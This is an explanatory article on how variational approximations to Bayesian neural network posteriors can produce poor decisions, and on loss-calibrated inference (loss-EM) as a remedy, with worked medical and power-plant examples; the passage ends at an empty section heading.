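# Poor decisions from approximate Bayesian neural networks, and loss-calibrated variational training as a remedy

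## Decisions, weight posteriors and variational inference

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. It averages its predictions over that distribution, so they reflect the uncertainty about the weights that remains after training. Researchers have studied these networks since the early 1990s. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) lists applications in medicine, aviation, civil engineering, hydrology and several other fields.

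The exact distribution over the weights cannot be computed for any network of useful size, so practitioners replace it with a simpler one, usually the one closest to the exact distribution overall. An approximation that is good overall can still be poor in the narrow range of probabilities where a small change would reverse a decision, such as whether to treat a patient or shut down a machine. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) proposed taking the costs of the later decision into account when fitting the approximation, a technique called loss calibration. *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Roberts and Gal, 2018) applied it to neural networks.

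### The posterior and the predictive distribution

With its weights fixed at some value w, a classification network turns an input x into a probability for each possible outcome y, written p(y | x, w). The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights chosen before any data arrive, often a Gaussian centred on zero. After the network has seen training data D, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights in the light of the data:

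p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The factor p(D | w), the likelihood, is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data. The denominator p(D), known as the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior, and it makes the posterior integrate to one. For a new input the prediction is again an average, this time over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

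The predictive distribution for an input x averages the predictions from every possible setting of the network's weights, with the posterior determining how much each prediction counts. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the output of an infinite ensemble. When networks that fit the data equally well give different predictions for x, the average spreads its probability over several outcomes.

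The integrals are hard to compute. The image-segmentation network in Cobb and colleagues' experiments is small by present standards but has 5,467,500 parameters, so computing its evidence means integrating a function with no convenient form over that many dimensions. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from the posterior without computing the evidence, gives exact results in the limit of infinitely many samples. Jospin and colleagues call it the best tool for sampling exact posteriors but note that it scales poorly to large networks, which is why approximations like those described below became popular.

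### Choosing by expected utility

In Bayesian decision theory, choosing a decision requires both a predictive distribution and a utility u(h, y), which measures how good decision h is when the outcome is y. The expected utility of h, also called its gain, is the average of u(h, y) over the predictive distribution. The Bayes decision is the h with the highest gain under the exact posterior. If every correct label has utility one and every wrong label has utility zero, the Bayes decision is the most probable label. With unequal stakes, it can be a label to which the network assigns low probability.

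The same gain can be computed in another order, which matters for everything built on it later. Fix the weights first and average the utility over outcomes:

ũ(w, h) = Σ u(h, y) p(y | x, w), summed over the outcomes y

Averaging ũ(w, h) over the posterior then gives the same result, but with a utility defined on weights. Here ũ(w, h) is the expected utility of decision h if w were the right setting. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) uses both forms, since most practical utilities are defined on outcomes while the approximation is over weights.

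In the standard example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Suppose that missing the disease has a loss of 95, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 5, and the right choice has no loss. The expected loss is 95p without treatment and 5(1 − p) with it, so treatment is better when p is above 0.05. At this threshold, one missed case counts as much as 19 needless treatments. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the general form of this argument to medicine, and *The threshold model revisited* restates it. Doctors should treat when the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected utility. Thresholds as low as 0.05 are common in clinical research. For example, *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluates its model at thresholds from 5% to 20%,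 for a complication whose typical rate is between 0.8% and 3.5%.

Costs and utilities are interchangeable here. Subtracting every cost from 95 gives utilities between 0 and 95 and does not change the threshold, because adding a constant to every utility raises the expected utility of every decision equally. Cobb and colleagues also convert costs to utilities in a made-up diabetes example, where the worst mistake, calling a severely ill patient healthy, costs £100 and becomes a utility of 0, while a correct diagnosis becomes a utility of 2. They warn against confusing these costs with the "loss" in deep learning. That loss is the quantity that training minimises, and for a probabilistic classifier it encodes an assumption about noise in the labels, whereas the utility describes the consequences of a mistake. Someone who multiplies the training loss for one class by ten to make errors on that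 class count for more has in effect changed the assumption about noise.

### Why exact inference can ignore the utility

The prior and the likelihood determine the posterior, and the utility u enters only afterwards, when somebody compares decisions. Inference and choice are therefore separate stages, and one posterior can serve users with different utilities. If a hospital decides that a missed case is only four times as bad as a needless procedure, its threshold moves to 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, and nobody has to retrain the network. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* works through this calculation for a missed cancer. For numerical predictions, the same posterior gives the mean of the predictive distribution for squared error, its median for absolute error, and one of its higher percentiles for an error measure that penalizes underestimates more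 than overestimates.

A more basic reason to keep the utility out of the posterior is that a posterior expresses belief about which weights are right, and the cost of a mistake is not evidence about that. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, consider updates that replace the log-likelihood with a loss the user chooses. They prove that the result is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is the negative log-likelihood, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data. Any other loss gives what they call a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing. It can be sensible, but its probabilities cannot be interpreted in the usual ways, for example as betting odds.

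The two-stage argument comes with a guarantee: if the prior and the likelihood are right, no other way of using the same data earns more utility on average. The guarantee holds for decisions that maximise expected utility under the exact posterior. In practice, as Lacoste-Julien and colleagues point out, people compute an approximation q, treat it as if it were the posterior, and take the decision that is best under q. Call that decision h(q) and the Bayes decision h(p). Judged by the exact posterior, the utility lost is

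regret = G(h(p)) − G(h(q))

where G is the gain under the exact posterior. Regret is never negative, since h(p) maximises G by definition, and it is zero whenever the two decisions coincide, however badly q misrepresents the posterior in other respects. Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, start from the same fact: decisions depend on the posterior only through its contribution to expected utility.

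Sampling does not restore the guarantee of optimal decisions. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues observe that a finite set of Monte Carlo samples is also an approximation, and it may contain little information about a rare region on which a decision depends. Regret measures only how much worse a decision is because of approximation, so a decision with zero regret can still be bad in practice if the prior or likelihood is wrong.

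### KL divergence and the evidence lower bound

Variational inference turns the search for an approximation into an optimisation problem. One picks a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q || p) = E[log q(w)] − E[log p(w | D)]

where both expectations run over weights drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It cannot be computed directly, since it contains the posterior and with it the unknown evidence. Writing p(w | D) as p(w, D) / p(D) isolates the troublesome part:

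KL(q || p) = E[log q(w)] − E[log p(w, D)] + log p(D)

The evidence p(D) does not depend on q. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the remaining terms with their signs reversed, and these are all computable:

ELBO(q) = E[log p(w, D)] − E[log q(w)]

Rearranged, log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q || p). Because the divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds the logarithm of the evidence, hence its full name, the evidence lower bound. The review *Variational Inference* (2016) also gives a form that shows what the objective rewards:

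ELBO(q) = E[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) || p(w))

The expected log-likelihood favours weights that explain the training data, and the divergence term penalises q for moving far from the prior. Neither term includes a utility, so two hospitals with the same data but opposite priorities would fit the same q.

KL(q || p) and KL(p || q) are different quantities. KL(q || p) averages over q, so it heavily penalizes a q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalizes a q that leaves out part of the posterior. Variational approximations therefore tend to be too narrow.

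### Mean-field Gaussians and Monte Carlo dropout

What remains is the choice of family, and two families recur throughout the work on loss calibration.

A mean-field family treats the weights as independent. In the Gaussian version, each weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the network with 5,467,500 parameters has about 10.9 million numbers to learn. A Gaussian that also recorded how every pair of weights varies together would need about 15 trillion. Blundell and colleagues train a mean-field network with Bayes by Backprop. At each step, the algorithm draws a standard Gaussian noise value ε for every weight, sets the weight to μ + σε, and computes gradients by backpropagation. Because only ε is random, the algorithm can compute gradients with respect to μ and σ and adjust both.

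A mean-field approximation ignores every correlation between weights, and minimising KL(q || p) then makes its variances too small when the weights are correlated. If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the best mean-field approximation finds the right means, but each of its variances is only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 times the true one, because a wider q would put probability where the posterior has little. How much these defects matter in real networks is an empirical question, studied in a separate literature.

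Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra parameters. Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, and it switches off a new random selection of units for each training example. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives this technique a Bayesian interpretation. Switching off a unit is the same as setting a column of the next weight matrix to zero, so a network with dropout has random weights. Its q is the distribution in which each column is either zero or equal to a learned value. The paper shows that minimising the usual dropout objective, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, approximately minimises the KL divergence from this q to the posterior of a related probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. To predict, one leaves dropout on, runs the input through the network T times, and averages the T outputs.

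The method works on networks already trained with dropout, which largely explains its popularity. But its q is rigid. Unless the dropout probability is also learned, training can change the values in the columns but cannot adjust the uncertainty about each weight separately. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes for students at the University of Groningen, still teaches both methods side by side.

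### A small error that changes the treatment

The doctor in the earlier example treats a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 0.05. Suppose the exact predictive distribution gives a patient a probability of 0.08, but the approximation gives 0.03. Under the approximation, the expected loss is 2.85 without treatment and 4.85 with it, so the doctor doesn't treat the patient. Under the exact distribution, the expected losses are 7.6 and 4.6, so the decision has a regret of 3.0. Among a thousand such patients, 80 have the disease, and treating nobody gives a total loss of 7,600, compared with 4,600 for treating everyone.

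For another patient, the exact probability is 0.60 and the approximation gives 0.80. This error is much larger but harmless, because both probabilities are far above the threshold.

| Exact probability | Approximate probability | True expected cost, untreated | True expected cost, treated | Choice under the approximation | Regret | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 4.6 | no treatment | 3.0 | 0.022 |
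| 0.60 | 0.80 | 57.0 | 2.0 | treatment | 0 | 0.092 |

The last column gives the KL divergence of the approximate predictive distribution from the exact one, computed with natural logarithms. It is about four times as large for the harmless error as for the one that leaves a patient without treatment. Someone who used KL divergence to choose between two approximations, each making one of these errors, would therefore choose the one that leaves the patient untreated.

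With these losses, if the approximate and exact probabilities fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold, the regret is 100 times the distance between the exact probability and 0.05. Such a mistake therefore causes little regret for a patient whose exact probability is close to the threshold, and much more for one whose exact probability is far from it.

An approximation fitted to the posterior over the weights can easily produce the dangerous error. Suppose the posterior falls into two separate groups of networks. One group holds 90% of the probability and gives this patient a 0.03 chance of disease; the other holds 10% and gives 0.53. The exact prediction is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.08. An approximation that reproduces the larger group perfectly and drops the smaller one predicts 0.03, and its divergence from the posterior, KL(q || p), is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. Dropping any other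 tenth of the posterior would give the same divergence, even if the networks in it agreed with the rest about every patient. The divergence here depends only on how much probability is missing, not on what the missing networks predicted or how harmful a wrong decision would be. KL(p || q) would be infinite for the same omission, but minimizing it requires averages over the posterior itself, which nobody can compute.

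### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, which does not involve costs. A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, among patients assigned an 8% risk of a disease, about 8% should have it. Jospin and colleagues use the word in this sense when they credit Bayesian networks with better calibration than ordinary ones. The tonsillectomy model's developers also sought this kind of calibration when they passed its outputs through a fitted sigmoid curve to bring them closer to the actual rate of bleeding.

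Loss calibration fits the approximation q in a way that accounts for the utility of the later decision. The 2011 method does this by fitting q to a utility-weighted posterior instead of the posterior itself. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning the approximation, which should still describe the uncertainty about the parameters reasonably well.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have no risk of the disease and half have a risk of 0.08. A model that assigns everyone the average risk, 0.04, is perfectly calibrated in the frequency sense. But 0.04 is below the treatment threshold of 0.05, so the clinic treats no one, at a regret of 3.0 for each patient in the second half. A model that predicts 0.80 whenever the true risk is 0.60 is badly calibrated, but the clinic still treats the right patients because both values are above the threshold.

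## The 2011 proposal to fit the approximation to the decision

Lacoste-Julien presented the outline of loss calibration, developed with colleagues, in a talk at Cambridge in July 2010. The full paper followed in 2011 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. The idea was already familiar outside Bayesian statistics, where researchers who train classifiers directly had long tailored the training objective to how serious each mistake was, using approximate measures called surrogate losses. Bayesian statisticians had mostly done this only in simple settings, such as regression with squared error.

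### Regret as a distance between distributions

The 2011 paper works with losses, so lower numbers are better. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown, such as the weights of a network or the temperature of a machine, and let L(θ, h) be the loss from decision h when θ is the truth. The risk of h is its expected loss under the exact posterior:

R(h) = ∫ L(θ, h) p(θ | D) dθ

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues define the discrepancy between the posterior and an approximation q as

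d_L(p || q) = R(h(q)) − R(h(p))

This is the regret defined earlier, written with losses and used to measure how far q is from the posterior. The best approximation in a family is the one with the smallest d_L. Morais and Pillow say that d_L is not a proper divergence because many different q can give a d_L of zero. The statistician Philip Dawid studied the same quantity in 1994, including which losses give it a unique minimiser.

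KL(p || q) is a special case. Suppose the task is to report a probability distribution over θ, and that reporting h costs −log h(θ) when θ is the truth, so a report that gave the truth little probability costs a lot. Someone who believes q minimises their expected cost by reporting q. The regret is then

d_L(p || q) = E_p[−log q(θ)] − E_p[−log p(θ | D)] = KL(p || q)

where E_p is an average over the posterior. KL(p || q) is therefore the right criterion for someone whose job is to publish a posterior. It has no such justification for other tasks, and standard variational inference minimises KL(q || p), which is not the regret for this task either. Expectation propagation, which builds up an approximation one data point at a time by matching means and variances, comes closer to minimising KL(p || q).

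Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show the difference exactly in a case where they can compute everything: regression with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With squared error, the best prediction under a Gaussian q depends only on its mean μ_q, and the two criteria are

d_L(p || q) = (μ_q − μ_p)ᵀ Λ (μ_q − μ_p)

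KL(q || p) = ½ (μ_q − μ_p)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_q − μ_p) + terms without μ_q

Here μ_p and Σ are the mean and covariance of the posterior, and Λ depends on where the test inputs lie. If the family contains a distribution with mean μ_p, both criteria select that mean. Otherwise they generally select different means, because the KL divergence weights errors by how tightly the data constrain each direction, while d_L weights them by their effect on predictions at the test inputs.

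This matters for sparse Gaussian processes, which reduce computation by allowing only k of the N coefficients in the mean to be nonzero. Finding the sparse mean with the lowest KL divergence takes on the order of k³ + Nk² operations. Finding the one with the lowest regret takes on the order of N³, as many as computing the exact posterior mean, so sparsity no longer reduces the computation. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues left finding a faster method as an open problem.

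### Three Gaussian fits to a power plant's temperature

In the paper's best-known example, the operator of a nuclear power plant is uncertain about its temperature. Running the plant above a critical temperature causes a meltdown and a large loss, while shutting it down causes a moderate loss at any temperature. The posterior over temperature has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical temperature. The operator approximates the posterior with a single Gaussian.

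Lacoste-Julien and colleagues draw three such Gaussians without giving numbers, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 90% of the posterior is a Gaussian centred on 300 degrees and 10% is a Gaussian centred on 400, each with a standard deviation of 10. The critical temperature is 380 degrees, a meltdown carries a loss of 100 and a shutdown a loss of 5. Shutting down then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of exceeding 380 degrees is above 0.05.

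| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 380 | Decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 310 | 31.6 | 0.098 | off | 0 |
| Gaussian with lowest KL(q \|\| p) | 300 | 10 | almost 0 | on | 4.8 |
| Gaussian with lowest KL(p \|\| q) | 310 | 31.6 | 0.013 | on | 4.8 |
| One Gaussian with lowest d_L | 350 | 20 | 0.067 | off | 0 |

Minimising KL(q || p) gives a Gaussian that covers the large peak and omits the small one. Minimising KL(p || q) gives a Gaussian with the posterior's mean and variance, but it still has too little probability in its upper tail. The Gaussian centred on 350 leads to the right decision even though it describes the temperature very poorly. It puts 68% of its probability between 330 and 370 degrees, where the posterior has about 0.1%.

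With only two possible decisions, d_L can take only two values here, 0 and 4.8. It separates the Gaussians that lead to a shutdown from those that don't but doesn't rank them within either group, so an algorithm that improves q in small steps could not use d_L to choose a direction. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues note that d_L can distinguish more finely between approximations when the task involves predictions over a continuous range of inputs. A more serious obstacle is that computing d_L requires the risk under the exact posterior, and anyone who could compute that risk would not need q.

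### Deriving loss-EM

To get round this, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues adapted expectation-maximisation (EM), a 1977 algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables. EM alternates between estimating the hidden variables and adjusting the model. Finding a good decision is similarly circular, because it requires an integral over θ, but the decision determines which parts of that integral need to be accurate. Others had already used EM to maximise an expected reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces one such method in reinforcement learning to Peters and Schaal in 2007, who built on work by Dayan and Hinton from 1997.

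The derivation needs a positive quantity to maximise, so it starts by converting the loss into a utility,

U(θ, h) = M − L(θ, h)

where M is a constant larger than any possible loss. The decision with the highest gain G(h) is then the one with the lowest risk. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral changes nothing:

log G(h) = log ∫ q(θ) [p(θ | D) U(θ, h) / q(θ)] dθ

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

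log G(h) ≥ ∫ q(θ) log [p(θ | D) U(θ, h) / q(θ)] dθ = B(q, h)

The lower bound B splits into two parts:

B(q, h) = E_q[log U(θ, h)] − KL(q || p)

As in ordinary variational inference, the ELBO can replace the −KL(q || p) term. The expected log-utility is the new part. To see what maximising B does to q, define the utility-weighted posterior

p̃_h(θ) = p(θ | D) U(θ, h) / G(h)

which multiplies the posterior by the utility that decision h would earn at each θ and then normalises the result. Substituting it into the bound gives

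log G(h) − B(q, h) = KL(q || p̃_h)

For a fixed decision, then, the best q is the one closest to the utility-weighted posterior. The algorithm, called loss-EM, starts from some decision and repeats two updates:

- E-step: hold h fixed and choose the q that minimises KL(q || p̃_h).
- M-step: hold q fixed and choose the h that maximises E_q[log U(θ, h)].

Neither update can lower the bound B. If the variational family contains the utility-weighted posterior, the E-step makes B equal to log G(h), so each full round leaves the true gain at least as high as before. Otherwise, only the bound is guaranteed not to fall.

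The M-step chooses the decision with the highest expected log-utility under q, rather than the highest expected utility, and the logarithm penalises low utilities more heavily. Suppose one decision earns 40 for certain and another earns 100 or 10 with equal probability under q. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 55, but its expected log-utility equals that of a certain 31.6, so the M-step chooses the certain 40. If q is unrestricted, the h that maximises B jointly with q is still the Bayes decision, because the maximum of B over q for any h is log G(h). But loss-EM updates q and h in turn, so it can stop at a point below the joint maximum.

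### The linearised version and the constant M

The logarithm also makes the M-step awkward to compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore replace log(M − L) with log M − L/M, which is accurate when losses are small compared with M. The updates become:

- E-step: minimise KL(q || p) + R_q(h) / M, where R_q(h) is the expected loss of the current decision under q.
- M-step: choose the h with the lowest R_q(h), which is the ordinary best decision under q.

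A loss of one-tenth of M changes the exact logarithm by −0.105 and the linear version by −0.1. A loss equal to M sends the exact logarithm to minus infinity but changes the linear version by only −1. An unrestricted q in the linearised E-step is proportional to p(θ | D) exp(−L(θ, h)/M), so if M is at least the largest loss, every θ keeps at least 0.37 of its posterior weight before normalisation. The linearised updates are easier, but for moderate M they are no longer ascent steps on any lower bound on the gain.

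Changing M affects q but not the Bayes decision. As M grows, the ratio between any two outcomes' utilities approaches 1, so the utility-weighted posterior approaches the posterior and loss-EM approaches standard variational inference. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues treat M as a setting that moves the linearised algorithm between the standard fit and one that gives the loss more weight. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues later worked out the general effect of such constants.

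### The test on Gaussian process classification

The paper's experiment uses Gaussian process classification. The model draws a function f from a Gaussian process and gives input x a positive label with probability Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The exact posterior has no closed form. When a Gaussian q approximates it, the predicted probability of a positive label is Φ(m(x)/s(x)), where m(x) is the mean of f(x) under q and s(x) grows with the variance of f(x) under q.

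If a false positive has loss c₊ and a false negative has loss c₋, predicting "positive" is best when the probability of the positive class exceeds c₊/(c₊ + c₋). When the losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so only the sign of m(x) matters and an error in the uncertainty s(x) doesn't change the decision. At a threshold of 0.05, predicting "positive" requires m(x)/s(x) to exceed −1.645, so an error in either m(x) or s(x) can reverse the decision.

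Lacoste-Julien and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 15 one-dimensional training inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They drew the true functions and labels from the model, so the model was correct by construction. They held the loss for a false negative at 1 and lowered the loss for a false positive in five steps, which moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. At the last step, the loss for a false negative is about 19 times the loss for a false positive, the same ratio as for the doctor in the earlier example. For each dataset they made predictions at 1,000 test inputs, which ranged from 0 to 1 as in training, from 0.2 to 1.2, or from 0.5 to 1.5. They repeated the experiment ten times.

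The 2011 paper compared the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation and loss-EM. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there. Expectation propagation does not use the loss. The paper's version of loss-EM starts from random decisions, applies the Laplace approximation to the utility-weighted posterior in the E-step, uses the linearised M-step, and stops when the decisions no longer change. With the constant M set to the maximum loss, it usually took fewer than five rounds.

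The score is the regret divided by the largest possible regret, which comes from always contradicting the Bayes decision. A method that scores 0 does as well as using the exact posterior, and 1 is the worst possible score. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues estimated the exact risks with long Monte Carlo runs and left out cases where every method scored zero. Each cell below gives the mean scores for Laplace / loss-EM / expectation propagation.

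| Threshold | Test inputs 0 to 1 | Test inputs 0.2 to 1.2 | Test inputs 0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | 0.0009 / 0.0009 / 0.0005 | 0.0027 / 0.0035 / 0.0023 | 0.0157 / 0.0187 / 0.0158 |
| 0.3875 | 0.0008 / 0.0008 / 0.0005 | 0.0031 / 0.0026 / 0.0024 | 0.0400 / 0.0371 / 0.0348 |
| 0.2750 | 0.0025 / 0.0022 / 0.0020 | 0.0088 / 0.0065 / 0.0035 | 0.0382 / 0.0387 / 0.0249 |
| 0.1625 | 0.0099 / 0.0084 / 0.0011 | 0.0207 / 0.0196 / 0.0031 | 0.0360 / 0.0370 / 0.0098 |
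| 0.0500 | 0.1891 / 0.1890 / 0.0033 | 0.1184 / 0.1183 / 0.0024 | 0.0414 / 0.0413 / 0.0011 |

Loss-EM scored better (lower) than Laplace in nine of the 15 conditions, the same in two and worse in four. Its largest proportional improvement was about a quarter, from 0.0088 to 0.0065. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues conclude that loss calibration helps when costs are asymmetric. The table supports this for moderate asymmetry, but at the most extreme ratio, where Laplace did worst, loss-EM improved the score by only 0.0001.

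Expectation propagation had lower regret than loss-EM in every condition. At the most extreme ratio with matched test inputs, regret was 0.1891 for Laplace, 0.1890 for loss-EM and 0.0033 for expectation propagation. Using a better approximation that ignored the losses therefore removed about 98% of the regret, while calibrating the Laplace approximation to them removed almost none. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues report this result and call their experiments a proof of concept.

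*Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) explains much of the gap. It compared several approximations with long sampling runs, on tasks such as telling handwritten threes from fives. When the posterior was far from Gaussian, its peak could be far from its mean. Laplace then underestimated the size of the mean and gave strongly under-confident predictions, while expectation propagation agreed almost perfectly with the sampling runs. Under-confidence pulls probabilities towards 0.5. This is harmless at a decision threshold of 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.05 it can raise the predicted probability above the threshold for an input whose true probability is 0.02. Loss-EM had the same weakness because it used Laplace in its E-step.

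Expectation propagation, the better inference method, took about ten times as long as Laplace in Nickisch and Rasmussen's timings. But loss-EM also needs several Laplace fits, and Lacoste-Julien and colleagues had to run it separately for every combination of costs and test inputs. With five cost ratios and three test ranges, they needed 15 runs per dataset, whereas a single expectation propagation fit can be used for all 15 combinations.

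The formula for the E-step's gradient suggests why loss-EM and Laplace gave such similar results. The likelihood contributes one term for each of the 15 training points, while the loss contributes only a single average over the 1,000 test points, so the loss has little influence on q. Each test point in that average pushes q towards the label chosen for it in the previous round, and pushes harder where a mistake would incur a larger loss.

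This part of the calculation uses no observed labels. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues contrast loss-EM with maximum entropy discrimination, a 1999 method that also combines a KL divergence with a penalty for errors, but counts errors against the labels in the training data. In loss-EM the labels come from what they call "our previous best guess", so this term cannot correct that guess if it was wrong. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues likewise observe that the utility part of the bound depends on the current approximation and not on the observed outcomes.

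### When the first decision is wrong

Suppose a plant has only two possible states, safe with probability 0.9 and hot with probability 0.1. Running it incurs a loss of 100 if it is hot and 0 if it is safe, while shutting it down incurs a loss of 5 in either state. With M = 100, the expected utility is 90 for "on" and 95 for "off", so the Bayes decision is "off". If q can be any distribution over the two states, standard variational inference finds the exact posterior, and the operator shuts the plant down.

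If loss-EM starts at "on", the utility is 100 in the safe state and 0 in the hot state. Multiplying by the posterior gives 0.9 × 100 = 90 and 0.1 × 0 = 0, so the utility-weighted posterior gives the hot state no probability. In the M-step, "on" then has an expected log-utility of log 100 = 4.605 and "off" has log 95 = 4.554, so the algorithm keeps "on", which is the wrong choice, and stops. The error arises because utility weighting distorts an approximation that would otherwise have been exact, and it results in a regret of 5 for every such plant.

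With M = 1,000, the utilities of "on" are 1,000 and 900, and the hot state still has a probability of 90/990 = 0.091. The expected log-utility is 6.898 for "on" and 6.903 for "off", so the algorithm switches to "off". Because "off" has a utility of 995 in both states, the next E-step leaves the posterior unchanged, and the algorithm stops with the right decision and the right q.

| M | Probability of "hot" after the first E-step | Expected log-utility of "on" | Expected log-utility of "off" | Next decision |
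|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.605 | 4.554 | on |
| 130 | 0.025 | 4.831 | 4.828 | on |
| 150 | 0.036 | 4.971 | 4.977 | off |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 6.898 | 6.903 | off |

The failure occurs even when the utility is not exactly zero, and it persists until M reaches about 135. The linearised version switches at almost the same value. The combination of steps in the Gaussian process experiment would need M above 190, although averaging over many test points in that experiment keeps the utilities further from zero.

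The first choice can also be too cautious. Suppose the plant is hot with probability 0.02, so running it is the better decision, and set M = 101. If loss-EM starts at "off", q equals the posterior, but the expected log-utility is 4.564 for "off" and 4.523 for "on", because the logarithm gives so much weight to the small chance of a utility of 1. The algorithm therefore keeps the plant shut. With this M, loss-EM keeps whichever decision it starts with for every probability of "hot" between about 0.01 and 0.53.

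To guard against this problem, one can run the algorithm starting from each decision and keep the result with the higher bound. In the original two-state case with M = 100, the bounds are log 90 and log 95, and the comparison correctly favours "off". This works because q is unrestricted, so each bound equals the logarithm of the true gain. With a restricted family, the gap between the bound and the log gain can differ between decisions, so the comparison may pick the wrong decision.

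The Gaussian fits to the power plant's temperature are such a case. Shutting down has a loss of 5 at every temperature, so weighting the posterior by the utility of "off" does not change it, and the best Gaussian is the standard one centred on 300 degrees. That Gaussian gives a meltdown almost no probability, so the M-step turns the plant on. Weighting by the utility of "on" then makes the dangerous temperatures even less probable. Loss-EM therefore ends at "on" from either starting decision, for any M above 100, and fails on the example that motivated it. Morais and Pillow found the same failure in their own version of the problem, where loss-calibrated variational inference left the reactor running and only their loss-calibrated expectation propagation shut it down.

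## Errors in approximate weight posteriors and when they change a decision, 2015 to 2026

A neural network has thousands or millions of unknown weights, whereas the power plant example had one unknown, its temperature. The mean-field and dropout families in common use since 2015 tend to fit a single peak of the posterior over these weights, leave out correlations between them and underestimate uncertainty between clusters of data. In very wide networks, a mean-field approximation can even fail to reflect the data. Whether such an error changes a decision depends on which combination of weights the decision relies on.

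### Two correlated weights

In the earlier example, two weights have a correlation of 0.9, and their mean-field variances are 0.19 times the true ones. Suppose each weight has a mean of 0 and a true variance of 1. If a prediction depends on the sum of the weights, the sum's true variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, but the approximation gives 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. If the prediction depends on their difference, the true variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, and the approximation again gives 0.38.

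Suppose a machine fails when the predicted quantity exceeds some limit, and its operator stops it when the probability of failure is above 0.05.

| Quantity | Limit | Exact probability of failure | Mean-field probability | Exact decision | Mean-field decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 0.152 | 0.0006 | stop | run |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.097 | run | stop |

With the doctor's losses of 95 and 5, the regret is 10.2 for the sum and 1.3 for the difference. If the limit for the sum were 5, the exact probability would be 0.005 and the approximate one nearly zero. The relative error would be very large, but the operator would be right to run the machine with either probability.

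In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) explain why the two errors have opposite signs. The approximate variance is 0.1 times the true variance for the sum and 1.9 times for the difference, so the two ratios average exactly 1. They prove that the ratios also average 1 for any Gaussian posterior when measured along its principal axes, the directions in which it has no correlations. A mean-field fit that is too confident in some of these directions must therefore be too uncertain in others.

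Whether the mean-field prediction is too uncertain or too confident depends on the input. The posterior in the example would arise from a linear regression with a prior variance of 1.9 for each weight and training inputs whose second feature is always the negative of the first. Such data constrain only the difference of the weights. The prediction for a new input of the same kind also depends on that difference, so the mean-field approximation makes it too uncertain. If the two features are equal, the prediction depends on the sum of the weights and is far too confident. Odgers and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear regression with equal prior variances, the mean-field predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the exact one.

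The overestimate can grow with the number of weights. If the prior stays the same and the data again constrain a single direction, spread evenly over all the weights, to a variance of 0.1, the mean-field variance in that direction is 0.19 with two weights and about 1.87 with 1,024. The second figure is almost the prior's 1.9, because each weight gets only a tiny share of the information in the data. In a test by Odgers and colleagues, also with 1,024 weights, the mean-field predictions were nearly indistinguishable from the prior's. Their evidence from neural networks is preliminary. They trained two networks on the same one-dimensional curve, and the one with 512 units per layer gave much wider intervals around the data than the one with 16.

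### One peak among many

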